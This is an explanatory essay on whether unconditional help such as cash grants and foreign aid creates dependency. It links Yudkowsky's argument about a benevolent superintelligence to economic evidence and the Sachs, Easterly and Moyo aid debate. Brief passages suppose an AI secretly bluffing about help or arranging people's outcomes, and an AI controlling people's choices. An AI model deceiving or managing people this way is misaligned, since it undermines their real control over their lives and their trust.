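# Does Unconditional Help Create Dependency? The Evidence, and What It Means for a Benevolent AI

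## The argument that a benevolent AI should hold back help

Unconditional help is assistance that people get regardless of how they behave or how much they earn. The simplest example is an unconditional monthly cash grant. Critics of poor relief, foreign aid and welfare have long argued that such help breeds dependency, meaning roughly that people who can count on it stop trying. Defenders reply that poverty itself wears people down and that help gives them the means to act. Economists have spent decades testing both claims against real programmes in rich and poor countries.

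The same worry appears in the debate over what a benevolent future AI, far more intelligent than any human, should do for people. Such an AI could presumably cure diseases, end poverty and run much of daily life. Some writers think it should do much less than it could, because people who got everything from a more powerful being would lose the ability to do things for themselves.

### Yudkowsky's two dangers

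Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a careful version of this argument in his January 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*. The essay is part of his Fun Theory series, about what would make life worth living in a future where most of today's problems had been solved.

He uses "optimization" to mean steering the future towards outcomes one prefers. People who live by their own strength steer their own futures, imperfectly, and can see some of the connection between their actions and the results. A helper steers the same future in roughly the same direction. When the helper is human, the person still has plenty to do. A friend who gets you a job interview, for example, has not worked out every other way you might have found a job, and cannot control how the interview goes. A far more intelligent helper might leave the person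 nothing to do.

Yudkowsky names two ways that help could go wrong. It could be so strong that it removes the links between a good outcome and the person's own choices (severed links), or people could believe it to be so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength (slackening). Either can occur without the other. A student may revise hard for an exam without knowing that her tutor has already arranged for her to pass, so her effort doesn't affect the result. Slackening requires only a belief that help will come, so another student may not bother to revise because he trusts his tutor to rescue him, even though the tutor will in fact let him fail.

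Humans have almost no experience of care from a much more intelligent being, so the evidence he offers comes from parents and children. He observes that some parents help their children so much that the children do not become strong. Children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund still have things they could do, but they don't need to do much, and their remaining motives are too weak to move them. He adds that the result depends on genes as well as surroundings, and that not every overhelped child ends up weak. The only other evidence in the essay is a remark he found in a commentary on evolution and morality, that organisms prefer rewarding themselves to getting rewards from a caretaker, and he warns that the citation may be bogus. The factual support is therefore one familiar impression about rich families, though that does not make it false.

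Yudkowsky also rejects two easy ways around this problem. The first is for the AI to bluff, letting people think that no help will come and then stepping in when things get bad. Writing a few months after the financial crash of 2008, he remarks that this did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might lie better, but he thinks people reasonably want real control over their lives, and a successful lie would deprive them of it. The second is to alter people so that they don't relax when they expect help. He would rather change people's environments before altering their minds.

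The case for restraint holds only if help weakens people enough to outweigh the good it does. A cure for malaria would still be worth providing even if it made the people it cured slightly lazier.

### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI improve the rules the world runs on and not intervene beyond that. The rules would be stable and understandable enough for people to learn them and use them to shape their own futures. The idea came from his realization that courts follow precedent so that people can predict what judges will do and plan around it. This predictability is worth more to them than a perfect verdict each time. He also compares the rules to gravity. He argues that people would pray to anything that resembled a god, but they don't pray to gravity to spare an aeroplane. They know it does not adapt to individual needs, so they study it and build accordingly.

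He had sketched the same remedy five years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked for a small set of background rules, meaning regularities of nature rather than legislation, that people could learn in reasonable time. His example of a present rule he would change is that people age, weaken and die. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series from later in January 2009, gives a smaller example, in which touching a hot stove might still raise a painful blister but glancing away for two seconds could no longer put anyone in a wheelchair for life.

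Yudkowsky would allow an enormous amount of help, but he would hold back help fitted to the individual, where the AI watches over one particular life and corrects its course. In aid and welfare, a fixed payment that everyone gets on known terms looks much more like the kind of rule he would allow than like that sort of intervention. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* was almost certain of preferring fixed rules about who gets what to an official who decides case by case how much each claimant deserves, or whether more money would only encourage idleness. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about an AI that tops up someone's earnings to a target leads him to a similar view. He concludes that a larger gift that ignores a person's efforts can constrain them less than a small one calculated from those efforts. His argument about severing the link between effort and outcome therefore counts against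 help that adjusts to the recipient, and it is fairly favorable to unconditional help.

The loss of effort is harder to avoid. Another commenter, speaking only from personal experience, wrote that they would lose all motivation to work if they knew that the AI had made the rules easier than independent life. Better rules are a form of help that people can rely on as they rely on gravity, so if trust in help saps effort, a world without ageing or ruinous accidents should sap it too. *31 Laws of Fun* comes closest to answering this when it says that a better world should replace drudgery with worthwhile challenge, so that its inhabitants grow stronger over time. The essays leave open the empirical question of whether people take up challenges once nothing forces them to.

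Yudkowsky also hedges the remedy. He presents it as a minimum that any other solution should match, and adds that he is "only human". In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a post from December 2008, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and shuts itself down when people no longer need it. But he says he should not program this vision into an AI, because an AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, not from its programmers' tastes. Restraint is thus his guess about what people would choose, and good evidence on how people respond to help would be a reason to revise it.

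### Which half of the argument data can reach

Slackening is the prediction that people who trust that help will come will try less than they would without it. Researchers can test whether they do and measure by how much.

The objection to severed links is partly a moral one. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that two people with identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, answered that they could, depending, for instance, on whether the person you love is real or a puppet with no inner life. He described this as a moral theory, "not an empirical theory" of brain states. On this view, a person whose success was secretly guaranteed has lost something even if they worked just as hard and felt just as proud. Employment records and questionnaires could not detect this loss, so findings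 about cash grants could not refute the claim that it matters. A reader who shares this value may accept every economic finding about aid and still want the AI to hold back help.

Other parts of the severed-links worry are factual. Researchers can find out whether a given form of help cuts the connection between effort and outcome, and what people do once they notice. *What I Think, If Not Why* also makes a factual claim, that people are happier when they steer their own lives, but Yudkowsky gives no reference for it.

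More recent versions of the worry rest largely on factual claims. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people become "happy slaves" to an AI that chooses their dinner, their vote and their partners. The reason to take it seriously is that people already seem eager to trade liberty for convenience. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tool that performs a task for someone still learning the skill takes away the activity that would have built it, so the harm depends on whether the person still produces, attempts and revises. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) draws a similar line between tools that widen people's options and tools that make decisions for them. In both 2026 papers, the harm depends on what the help replaces rather than how generous it is. Findings about giving people money may therefore not apply to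 a machine that writes their essays, because money widens their options and leaves them to do the work themselves.

### Three meanings of dependency

People who argue about dependency often slide between three different things.

Long receipt means only that someone gets help for many years. A widow with a bad back who has drawn the same allowance for fifteen years is dependent in this sense. That alone does not show that the allowance changed her, since she may still need it because her back never got better.

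Making less effort while receiving help is a change in behaviour. For example, a waiter might give up his Sunday shift once he starts receiving a monthly grant. He is in effect using the money to take a day off, and if the grant stopped he could probably ask for the shift back.

Being less able or willing to manage once help ends is the most serious of the three, because it outlasts the help. A man whose daughter has handled his bills for ten years cannot work out how to pay the electricity bill when she moves abroad. Yudkowsky's children who never become strong are dependent in this way. The man may have worked full-time throughout, so a study of working hours would miss his problem, just as a study of bill-paying would miss the waiter's.

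### Measuring agency

Dependency is said to damage agency, a person's capacity and readiness to set goals and act on them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, defines it similarly, as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately by taking action. Researchers can't measure agency directly, so they count or ask about things that should accompany it.

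- Work, meaning whether people have paid jobs and for how many hours. A mother keeps her three mornings at the bakery after the grant begins.
- Enterprise, meaning whether they start or expand a business. A man buys a second-hand sewing machine and takes in repairs.
- Persistence, or how long someone stays with a difficult task. A pupil tries a fractions problem four ways before she raises her hand.
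- Sense of control, which researchers get from survey questions about whether one's life depends on one's own actions. A tenant believes that complaining will get the boiler mended.
- Decision-making power, usually inside the household. A wife can take a feverish child to the clinic without asking anyone's permission.

Work is the easiest of these to count, but it is a rather crude measure. Someone who gives up night shifts to finish a nursing course is recorded as working less, although she is pursuing a goal of her own. Sense of control can mislead in the opposite direction, because a person whose helper secretly arranged everything would still report feeling in control. Yudkowsky wants to steer his life and "not just believe that I do", and this measure cannot distinguish between the two.

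### Why a comparison group matters

Employment among people who receive a cash grant can fall even when the grant itself raises it. In an invented example, 60% of the people who enrol for a grant in one town have jobs when the payments start, and 57% have jobs a year later. But the town's cannery closed that spring, and among similar people who got no grant, the share with jobs fell from 60% to 55%. The recipients therefore did two percentage points better than they would have done without the money.

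The effect of help is the difference between what happened to the people who got it and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers use a comparison group of people who did not get the help but resemble the recipients as closely as possible. It is easy to choose a bad one. People mostly get help because something has gone wrong, so comparing welfare claimants with everyone else largely measures the misfortune that led them to claim. The trust-fund observation has a similar weakness. Heirs to great fortunes differ from other children in their parents, schools and friends as well as their money, and people talk more about idle heirs than about those with careers.

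In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the help. For example, two thousand people apply, a computer picks a thousand at random, and researchers follow both halves. With enough people, the halves will be alike on average, even in ambition or family troubles that nobody thought to record, so researchers can credit the help with any later difference too large to be luck. But most trials end after a few years and the participants know it, so these trials don't show how people behave when they fully trust that the help will continue.

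In a natural experiment, a real event or rule sorts people into groups almost by chance. If a government pays an allowance for every child born from 1 January onwards, families with a baby on 2 January hardly differ from families with a baby on 30 December, except that they get the money. Researchers have to show that nothing else changed at the cut-off and that families could not choose their side of it, and the comparison is seldom as clean as one based on a random draw by computer. But natural experiments let researchers study help that lasts for decades and reaches a whole population.

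### Which evidence bears on which sense

Welfare records show how long people received benefits, but not why. To learn whether long receipt changed the claimants or their children, researchers also need a natural experiment. Cash-grant trials give their strongest evidence on how much effort people make while they are being helped. They can show how the help affected people's later ability and will only if researchers follow up after the payments stop.

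Lottery wins, inheritances and permanent dividends come closest to the slackening Yudkowsky describes, because recipients have good reason to believe the money is theirs for life. Lost ability is easiest to see in experiments where a helper does the task itself and then stops helping, though these experiments tend to be short and their tasks narrow. Cross-country statistics on foreign aid are the hardest to interpret, because they mostly concern the effort of governments, aid goes to countries already in trouble, and nobody can observe how a country such as Malawi would have done without aid.

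## How help could weaken or strengthen initiative

A monthly grant might let one person drop a Sunday shift and another buy the van she needs to start a removals business. A researcher who looked only at average hours of work might conclude that the grant had no effect. Economists, psychologists and development specialists have proposed several ways help could make people try less, and several ways it could make them try more. These mechanisms lead to different predictions, especially about what happens after the help stops, so researchers can sometimes tell them apart.

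### The income effect

People who become richer tend to take more free time, just as they buy more of other things they like. The income effect is the change in how much people work when they become richer but their pay for an extra hour stays the same. Suppose a warehouse worker on $20 an hour works four extra hours on Saturdays because the $80 covers his heating bill. Once a grant pays the bill, another $80 would only buy him a meal out, and he would rather have the morning off.

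The oldest argument that cash makes people idle is that an adult who gets a windfall should work less and earn less. Baird, McKenzie and Özler describe this as the clear prediction of the basic economic model in their World Bank working paper, *The effects of cash transfers on adult labor market outcomes*.

Economists often express the income effect as the number of cents by which earnings fall for each extra dollar of unearned income. If the figure were ten cents, a grant of $1,000 a month would cut the recipient's earnings by $100 and leave them $900 better off. They would work less but lose no ability, and their hours should recover when the grant ends. Lottery wins are one of the cleanest tests of the income effect, because a prize doesn't change anybody's wage. A short trial will probably understate the effect of a lifelong grant, since $1,000 a month for two years adds much less to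 a person's wealth than $1,000 a month for life.

### Benefit withdrawal

Some help shrinks as the recipient earns more. The benefit withdrawal rate is the share of each extra dollar earned that the recipient loses in benefits. Suppose a helper guarantees $1,000 a month to someone who could take a part-time job paying $800 a month. With the job, their total monthly income is $1,000 + $800 × (1 − withdrawal rate).

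| Withdrawal rate | Income without the job | Income with the job | Gain from working | Cost to the helper if they work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $200 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,400 | $400 | $600 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,800 | $800 | $1,000 |

If the job takes 80 hours a month, it pays $10 an hour before any benefits are withdrawn. At a 50% withdrawal rate, the recipient is left with $5 an hour. At 100% they gain nothing, and they lose money once they have paid the bus fare, so someone who turns the job down may be as ambitious as anyone else.

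A grant is unconditional only if it isn't reduced as the recipient earns more. Many welfare programmes cut payments steeply as earnings rise, so when their claimants avoid work, the cause may be the rate of these cuts and not the size of the payment.

Helpers withdraw benefits as earnings rise because it saves money. Suppose someone with no earnings gets $1,000. If the helper withdraws benefits at a rate of 100%, or a dollar for every dollar earned, payments stop once earnings reach $1,000. At 50%, payments continue until earnings reach $2,000. A shop assistant earning $1,500 would get nothing at the 100% rate, but at 50% she gets $250 and keeps only half of any overtime pay. A lower rate therefore gives the poorest people more reason to work, but it weakens the incentive for some people who earn slightly more.

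The agricultural economist E. C. Pasour argues against state welfare in *The Samaritan's Dilemma and the Welfare State* (1991), published by the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). He reasons that if help grows as income falls, recipients have an incentive to earn less, and he concludes that the only way to prevent this is to withhold the aid. But a flat grant would not create that incentive, because it does not grow as income falls. It would still have an income effect, meaning that people may work less because they have more money. Pasour does not estimate how large that effect is.

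Researchers can test whether withdrawing benefits as earnings rise discourages work by studying rule changes that alter the withdrawal rate for some claimants but leave the guaranteed amount unchanged. If it does, claimants' earnings should cluster just below any level at which benefits start to fall. Claimants should also work more again once the benefit ends, unless they have been out of work for so long that employers no longer want them.

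### The AI that adds $250

Yudkowsky's example in *Free to Optimize* amounts to a benefit with a 100% withdrawal rate, though he doesn't describe it that way. An AI's goal is for a man to end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that he will make $999,750 on his own, so it gives him $250, and he then makes the $999,750 as he would have anyway. Had it forecast $400,000, it would have given him $600,000, so he would have ended up with a million however little he was going to earn.

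Yudkowsky thinks the man's efforts made no difference, even though he earned 99.975% of the money, because the AI would have topped him up to $1,000,000 anyway. He compares this AI with one that gives the man a flat $1,000,000 and leaves him to earn what he can, so that he finishes with $1,999,750. The second AI gives four thousand times as much, but every dollar the man earns adds to his total, and if he takes a month off he is poorer by a month's earnings. Yudkowsky therefore finds the larger gift less intrusive.

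He puts the objections into a dialogue between a critic and a defender of this view. The critic says the outcome plainly does depend on the man's work, because the AI hands over $250 and leaves. If the man then did nothing, he would have only $250.

The defender answers with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that you will take that box and leave a second, smaller prize. People who would take only the closed box, as the defender would, treat their choice as determining what is inside, even though the predictor has already acted. By the same reasoning, if the man had been the sort to slack off, the AI would have foreseen it and given him the full million.

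The critic's better objection is that the defender's preferences now depend on how the AI thinks. Suppose two AIs each give him $250. He is happy with the one that had only $250 to give, but objects to the one that worked out the sum from a detailed forecast. It is hard to see how a well-meaning AI could help someone who judges its reasoning as well as its actions and their results. The defender replies that whether the AI's reasoning matters to him depends on what is at stake. He wouldn't care who cured cancer, but he wants to earn a million dollars himself, partly for the sake of the effort. He adds that an AI that wasn't aiming at $1,000,000 would probably never have settled on exactly $250.

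A commenter on the essay offered what seems a simpler answer, that the man need only care about what the AI would have done if he had worked more or less, not about its thoughts. A follow-up comment added that outcomes should differ in proportion to the difference in his actions. The withdrawal rate measures that proportion, and a helper can publish it in advance.

The dialogue doesn't mention that a flat grant of a million dollars would probably have a far larger income effect than an unexpected $250. The man with the top-up works as hard as ever, at least until he finds out about it, while the man with the flat grant may retire. The flat grant, which Yudkowsky prefers, keeps the link between effort and outcome but gives people more reason to work less.

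### The Samaritan's dilemma

A helper may know that her help discourages effort and still be unable to stop. The economist James Buchanan described this problem as a game between a giver and a recipient in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Sescon sets out the payoffs in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, where each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

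| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Giver helps** | Giver 4, recipient 3 | Giver 3, recipient 4 |
| **Giver does not help** | Giver 2, recipient 2 | Giver 1, recipient 1 |

The giver does better by helping, whether the recipient works more (4 against 2) or less (3 against 1). The recipient can see this, and since he expects help, he prefers to work less (4 against 3). They end up with help and less work, and neither can do better by changing course alone. The giver would like to threaten to stop helping, and if she did stop, he would work more, because he prefers 2 to 1. But she would then get 2 instead of the 3 she already has, so he has no reason to believe the threat.

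Buchanan called this the active version. In his passive version, the giver would rather not help someone who is working, but would rather help an idle person than let him go without. Two outcomes are then stable. Either the recipient works and gets nothing, or he doesn't work and she helps him. Which one occurs depends largely on who commits first. Sescon compares the giver's position to paying a ransom.

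Buchanan's remedy was for givers to accept the short-term pain of refusing, which he called strategic courage. He feared that people in rich modern societies had become too "soft" for it, as an article on the economics site ProMarket explains. Givers can also commit themselves by announcing rules in advance or by leaving the decision to an agent who has to follow them.

But in this game the recipient gets his favourite outcome, and the giver loses because she wanted her gift to change him. Economists often use "Samaritan's dilemma" to refer to harm to recipients, but ProMarket points out that Buchanan was also worried about harm to Samaritans. His model gives charity no value in itself, so the giver takes no pleasure in giving or in seeing the recipient better off. If she did, she might be content to help someone who worked less, and she would have no dilemma. *Altruism and Strategic Courage.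 Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to the model and similarly concludes that an altruistic giver faces the dilemma only if she also feels worse when the recipient fails to respond.

Sescon argues that the kind of help matters as well. He imagines a farm household that works four hours a day on a small plot and still goes short of food. If a donor supplies just enough food to fill the gap, the household keeps working four hours. If the donor supplies more, the household may cut back to two. But if the household also has four hectares it can't yet farm, a small tractor and some training could raise its hours to eight, because they make each hour of work worth more. A household with no extra land may rent the tractor out and work less.

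Sescon then found in Philippine household data that gifts and remittances were associated with shorter working hours overall, as the dilemma implies, but with longer hours among people who already worked a lot. Relatives also send money to people who have lost work, which may partly explain the overall association.

*Transmuting Samaritan's Dilemmas in Irrigation Aid* (2010) applies the same idea to shared irrigation systems. Aid can discourage farmers from doing their part, but if the payoffs favour joint investment, both sides can benefit.

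A Samaritan's dilemma is distinctive because effort falls before any help arrives. A government that expects donors to pay after every flood may not build flood walls. The income effect can't explain this, because nobody has given the government any money yet. If the donors convinced the government that they would not pay, it would probably start building.

### Lost practice

Doing a task for someone may take away the practice that keeps up their skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a model of AI use in which effort raises a worker's chance of becoming more skilled, so any help that leads people to try less now can leave them less capable later.

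Very reliable help makes the loss of skill worse. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm can leave a task to an AI, with a worker to step in when it fails. The worker loses skill on days when the AI works. As the AI improves, the worker is needed less often and so gets less practice. The firm can keep the worker involved, giving up some output now to have a more skilled worker later.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) treats lost skill as a disadvantage that people face when they stop using AI, and that grows the longer they have used it. This would make dependency hard to notice while the help lasts. All three papers' models assume a link between practice and skill, so they work out the consequences of fading skills but don't measure how fast skills fade.

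Cash leaves people to do their own tasks, so lost practice matters mainly for help that does the task itself. If people do worse after such help is taken away, researchers have to rule out learned helplessness before attributing the decline to lost practice. In learned helplessness, people stop trying because they have come to believe that their actions make no difference.

### Overriding and undercutting self-help

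Ellerman (2007), writing mainly about foreign aid and community projects in *Helping self-help*, claims that most outside help damages people's capacity to help themselves. He describes two ways this happens.

Helpers override people's own efforts when they decide what people should do and then reward them for doing it. Ellerman compares such helpers to someone hovering over a maze in a helicopter, who can see the way out and uses instructions and rewards to push people along it. He thinks that people who make a change only for the money will do it badly and won't keep it up. In his example of better help, a parent gives a daughter at college $100 when the bus fare to visit her uncle and aunt is $50. If she can spend the money on anything and still makes the trip, she already wanted to go and lacked only the fare. If the gift is conditional on the trip, her parent has supplied a motive as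 well as the money. By this standard, unrestricted money is a good form of help because it leaves the motive to the recipient.

Ellerman argues that long-term relief for anyone in need undercuts people's efforts because it rewards them for staying in need. This is close to Pasour's complaint about withdrawal, and it is a weak objection to a grant that continues when the recipient prospers. But Ellerman also claims that charity reinforces people's doubts about their own ability even when it comes with no rewards or penalties, which would apply to unconditional help. He supports this claim largely by citing thinkers such as the American philosopher John Dewey, and he doesn't measure anyone's confidence.

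He also doesn't think helpers can avoid the problem by funding only what local people already want to do. This may work at first, but once word gets out that an agency is giving money freely, people start to invent projects to get it. He suggests copying insurers, who make customers pay part of each claim so that they still have a reason to be careful. An aid agency could ask communities to match its money, or to pay for the first stage of a project themselves.

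His most interesting source is Robert Marjolin, a French architect of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War. In a 1952 memo, Marjolin wrote that the idea that American aid would always be available was "a factor destructive of willpower". The aid then wound down, partly because of the Korean War, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had continued.

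If Ellerman is right, projects that outsiders designed should tend to collapse when the money stops, while projects recipients had already chosen should survive. We should also find that people on long-term relief are less confident in their abilities than similar people without it.

### How help could raise effort

Some people want to work more but can't afford to start. A woman may know of a job across the city but lack the bus fare and the clothes for an interview. Baird and colleagues report that in low- and middle-income countries, money for job search or for starting a business tends to increase adults' work and earnings, probably because recipients no longer lack cash and can better bear the risk. Transfers without a focus on employment mostly made little or no difference to how much adults worked, though the elderly and some refugees worked less. If money removes such an obstacle,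 the gains should be largest for people with the least savings, and should continue after the payments end for as long as the person keeps the job or business.

Help can also act as insurance. Suppose a farmer can plant a safe crop that brings in $600 every year, or a riskier one that brings in $1,000 in four years out of five and $100 in the fifth. The riskier crop earns $820 a year on average, but his family needs $400 a year to eat, so he plants the safe one. With a guaranteed $300 a year, he would have $400 even in the worst year, so he could plant the riskier crop. Insurers worry about the opposite reaction, moral hazard, in which insured people take less care. A guarantee could have both effects on the same person.

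A risk worth taking can still turn out badly. In an Innovations for Poverty Action study of cash and a youth employment programme in Rwanda, both kinds of help led young people to "stick their necks out" in self-employment before the covid pandemic. They then lost more in the crisis than the comparison group. A researcher who visited only after the crisis could have mistaken their losses for a lack of enterprise.

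Psychologists have suggested that money worries weaken initiative, because someone who spends the day working out how to pay the rent has less attention for anything else. If so, help would improve concentration, sleep and planning, perhaps within weeks, and the improvement would fade if the worries came back. Working hours could rise or fall, since a calmer person might look for a better job or give up a second one.

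The most ambitious claim for help is that it can free people from a poverty trap, in which being poor keeps them poor. Suppose a rickshaw driver takes $5 a day and pays $2 of it to rent the rickshaw. He needs the other $3 to live on, so he can't save the $300 that a rickshaw costs, and nobody will lend it to him. If he got $50, he would probably spend it and be back where he started. A single gift of $300 would let him buy a rickshaw and keep the full $5 a day for as long as it lasted, so he would no longer need help.

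The United Nations Millennium Project, which the economist Jeffrey Sachs directed, made the same argument about whole countries in 2005. It called for a "big push" of investment in areas such as health, schools and roads to raise a country's capital until growth could sustain itself. Ellerman answers with the economist Albert Hirschman's 1958 objection to earlier versions of this plan, that a country able to plan, coordinate and absorb such a push would hardly be underdeveloped. The objection applies less to the rickshaw driver, who already knows how to drive and lacks only the $300.

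The effects of a one-off gift years later should show whether the recipient was in a poverty trap. If a rickshaw driver was trapped, the gift should keep him ahead of similar drivers who got nothing. If he was only short of cash, the others will save up, buy their own rickshaws and catch up.

| Mechanism | While the help lasts | After the help ends | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income effect | Less paid work, especially if the gift is large and permanent | Hours return to roughly their old level | Lottery wins, inheritances, permanent dividends; cash trials |
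| Benefit withdrawal | Less work where people keep little of what they earn | Work recovers, unless long absence has made people harder to employ | Changes in welfare rules |
| Samaritan's dilemma | Less effort, even before help arrives | Effort rises if people believe that the help has really stopped | Studies of whether aid displaces recipients' own taxes and effort |
| Lost practice | Tasks go as well as before, or better | People do worse unaided, especially after long help | Experiments that take away a helper or an AI tool |
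| Overriding self-help | People do what the helper pays for | Projects lapse | Follow-up of aid projects |
| Undercutting self-help | Less confidence and fewer projects of people's own | Confidence stays low | Surveys of sense of control; long-run aid and welfare studies |
| Money for tools, travel or job search | More work or enterprise | Gains last as long as the job or business does | Cash trials with later follow-up |
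| Insurance against bad luck | More risk-taking, and some failures | People become cautious again, but successful ventures continue | Cash and guaranteed-income trials |
| Less scarcity and stress | Better concentration and planning; hours could go either way | Gains fade if money worries return | Surveys and tests of attention in cash trials |
| Escape from a poverty trap | Earnings rise once the gift is large enough | Recipients stay ahead of similar people who got nothing | Long-run follow-up of large one-off grants; cross-country studies of aid and growth |

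## Foreign aid and growth: Easterly, Moyo, Sachs and the cross-country studies

If poor countries are in a poverty trap, enough aid should start growth that continues after the aid ends. But if aid teaches governments and citizens to wait for more of it, their economies should grow more slowly than they would have without it. Economists have tried for decades to find out which happens by comparing the aid countries receive with their economic growth.

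The comparison is a loose test of unconditional help. It mostly covers official aid, which is grants and cheap loans from governments and bodies such as the World Bank. Donors often attach conditions to this money and cut it as the recipient gets richer. Much of it isn't meant to promote growth. Western donors allocate over $200 billion a year, and Dreher (2025), in *When aid misses the target*, argues that a large share serves goals other than sustained development.

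Edwards (2014), in *Economic Development and the Effectiveness of Foreign Aid*, describes three camps. Jeffrey Sachs and others think rich countries have given too little. William Easterly and Dambisa Moyo think official aid has done harm, partly by creating dependency. A third, quieter camp wants to test particular programmes one at a time. Easterly and Moyo are pessimistic for rather different reasons, only some of which concern people's willingness to help themselves.

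### Sachs: too poor to save

Sachs argued in *The End of Poverty* (2005) that people in the poorest countries can't save enough to replace the tools, roads and livestock they already have. Suppose each person in a country has $900 of capital and produces $300 a year. Capital wears out at 5% a year and the population grows by 2%, so people have to invest 7% of $900, or $63 each, to keep the same capital per head. But they need nearly all of the $300 to live on and can save only $15, so the next year they have less capital per head and produce less.

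Now suppose aid raises capital to $3,000 a head, so that each person produces $1,000. Each person needs to invest $210 to keep capital at that level and can afford to save $250. The economy can then grow without further aid, which was the aim of the big push.

The argument is about capital, so it doesn't depend on poor people being either lazy or unusually enterprising. In his 2009 article *Aid Ironies*, Sachs lists the sort of help he has in mind, including bed nets against malaria, vaccines, all-weather roads and support for small farmers. He would cut back shipments of American food. He also names countries he thinks graduated from aid, including South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia.

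### Easterly: planners without feedback

Easterly, an economist at New York University who used to work at the World Bank, made his case in *The White Man's Burden* (2006). In *Why Doesn't Aid Work?*, an excerpt from the book, he observes that the West spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades and still had not got 12-cent malaria medicines to the children who needed them. He blames planners, who set grand goals from above and share responsibility so widely that nobody answers for failure. He prefers searchers, who look for something people want, try it and find out whether it works.

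A shopkeeper who sells bad shoes soon hears about it because customers bring them back. Poor people who get a useless aid project can't return it or vote the agency out. Easterly adds that agencies often evaluate their own work, and that his students wouldn't study very hard if he let them grade themselves. In this account, the people who lack a reason to try are mostly the helpers rather than the recipients.

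His opening example supports the same point. Amaretch, a ten-year-old in Ethiopia, gets up at three in the morning to collect eucalyptus branches, then carries them into Addis Ababa to sell. She wants to go to school. It is hard to blame her family's trouble on too little effort.

Easterly does say that development comes from the "homegrown efforts" of entrepreneurs and reformers. While the West agonised over a few tens of billions of dollars in aid, he writes, people in India and China raised their incomes by $715 billion. This may show that aid plays a small part in development, but not that it made anyone less enterprising. He also praises PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave mothers cash on condition that their children went to school and to health clinics, and suggests something similar for Ethiopia, so he evidently has no general fear of giving poor families money.

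The economist Branko Milanovic replied to Easterly that donors gave much of the $2.3 trillion to win allies or to provide work for their own companies, so it is no surprise that the money didn't buy bed nets. Deepak Lal, another economist, thought Easterly was too hopeful. He argued that making agencies accountable won't help much if the aid has to pass through governments willing to withhold food from their opponents.

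### Moyo: governments that answer to donors

Moyo, a Zambian economist who had worked at Goldman Sachs, made dependency central to her argument in *Dead Aid* (2009). She criticises the money that African governments receive from foreign governments and organisations like the World Bank. According to William Vocke's summary of a talk she gave in April 2009, she called disaster relief vital and help from charities positive, but thought both were "relatively small beer" beside the $50 billion a year in large aid flows.

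Moyo reasons that a government normally needs its citizens, if only for their taxes, but can ignore them if donors pay the bills. She also complains that donors treat Africans as children who can't develop without being shown how. Easterly calls this the most compelling part of the book in *Review of Dambisa Moyo’s book Dead Aid* (2009), which the *London Review of Books* commissioned and then rejected.

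Moyo describes Africans as capable adults whom other people manage as if they were children, whereas Yudkowsky's overhelped children actually become weak. Her remedy is for donors to stop managing them, which leaves open whether a grant without management would do any harm. But she also claims that aid reduces local saving and makes African exports less competitive. Easterly adds that it draws skilled people away from business into aid agencies, or into starting organisations that exist to win aid contracts. These people still show initiative, but they direct it at donors.

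Easterly thinks Moyo overstates how definitive her evidence is. He points out that donors may give a lot to Africa because things there are bad, and that aid has had successes in health, such as vaccination campaigns and the fight against river blindness. Still, he says it "hits you between the eyes" that after hundreds of billions of dollars in aid, African living standards at the end of the millennium were barely above their level at independence. Without a comparison group, though, this doesn't show that aid failed, because African countries also went through wars and falls in export prices.

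Sachs replied angrily to Moyo. He pointed out that she had reportedly gone to Harvard and Oxford on scholarships, and accused her of seeing nothing wrong with denying an African child a $10 bed net. He ignored her exemption for charity, but that exemption covers less than it seems to, because rich governments finance much of the work against malaria through bodies such as the Global Fund.

Sachs's most useful example is Rwanda, whose president had just praised Moyo's book. By Sachs's figures, Rwanda imported about $800 million of goods a year and exported about $250 million, and aid paid for around $450 million of the imports. Without aid, he wrote, Rwanda's health successes and growth would collapse. He meant this as a defence of aid, but it could also be evidence of the dependency Moyo describes. In her reply, Moyo recalled that when she was at Harvard, Sachs taught there that lasting development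 comes from private enterprise.

Sachs lists South Korea and Taiwan as countries that received aid until they no longer needed it, while Easterly puts them among the countries that escaped poverty with hardly any aid as a share of income. South Korea can support either account depending on the dates chosen, because it received a great deal of American aid in the 1950s and much less during its later export boom.

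### Why aid and growth are hard to connect

Aid tends to go to countries in trouble, so large amounts of it often coincide with poor growth. Donors may also favour countries with good policies, which would have grown anyway, and this makes aid look more effective than it is. Dreher and his fellow economist Sarah Langlotz made both points in the World Economic Forum's *Does foreign aid boost growth?* (2015) and concluded that correlations alone can hardly provide insight.

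The usual way of measuring aid, as a share of a country's income, adds to the problem. A country with an income of $10 billion and aid of $1 billion has an aid share of 10%. If its income rises to $12 billion and aid stays the same, the share drops to about 8%. According to *Through the Looking-Glass, and What OLS Found There*, this sort of effect of growth on aid is the main link between the two. Adding some commonly used control variables can make it seem that aid causes growth instead.

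The standard way to address this problem is to find an instrument, something that changes how much aid a country gets but affects its growth in no other way. If the price of wheat in Kansas determined how much food aid a country received, and had no other effect on that country, researchers could compare years of high and low aid without worrying that the country's own troubles had caused the difference. Good instruments are scarce because a variable that affects aid usually affects growth in other ways too.

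### Does aid work where policy is good?

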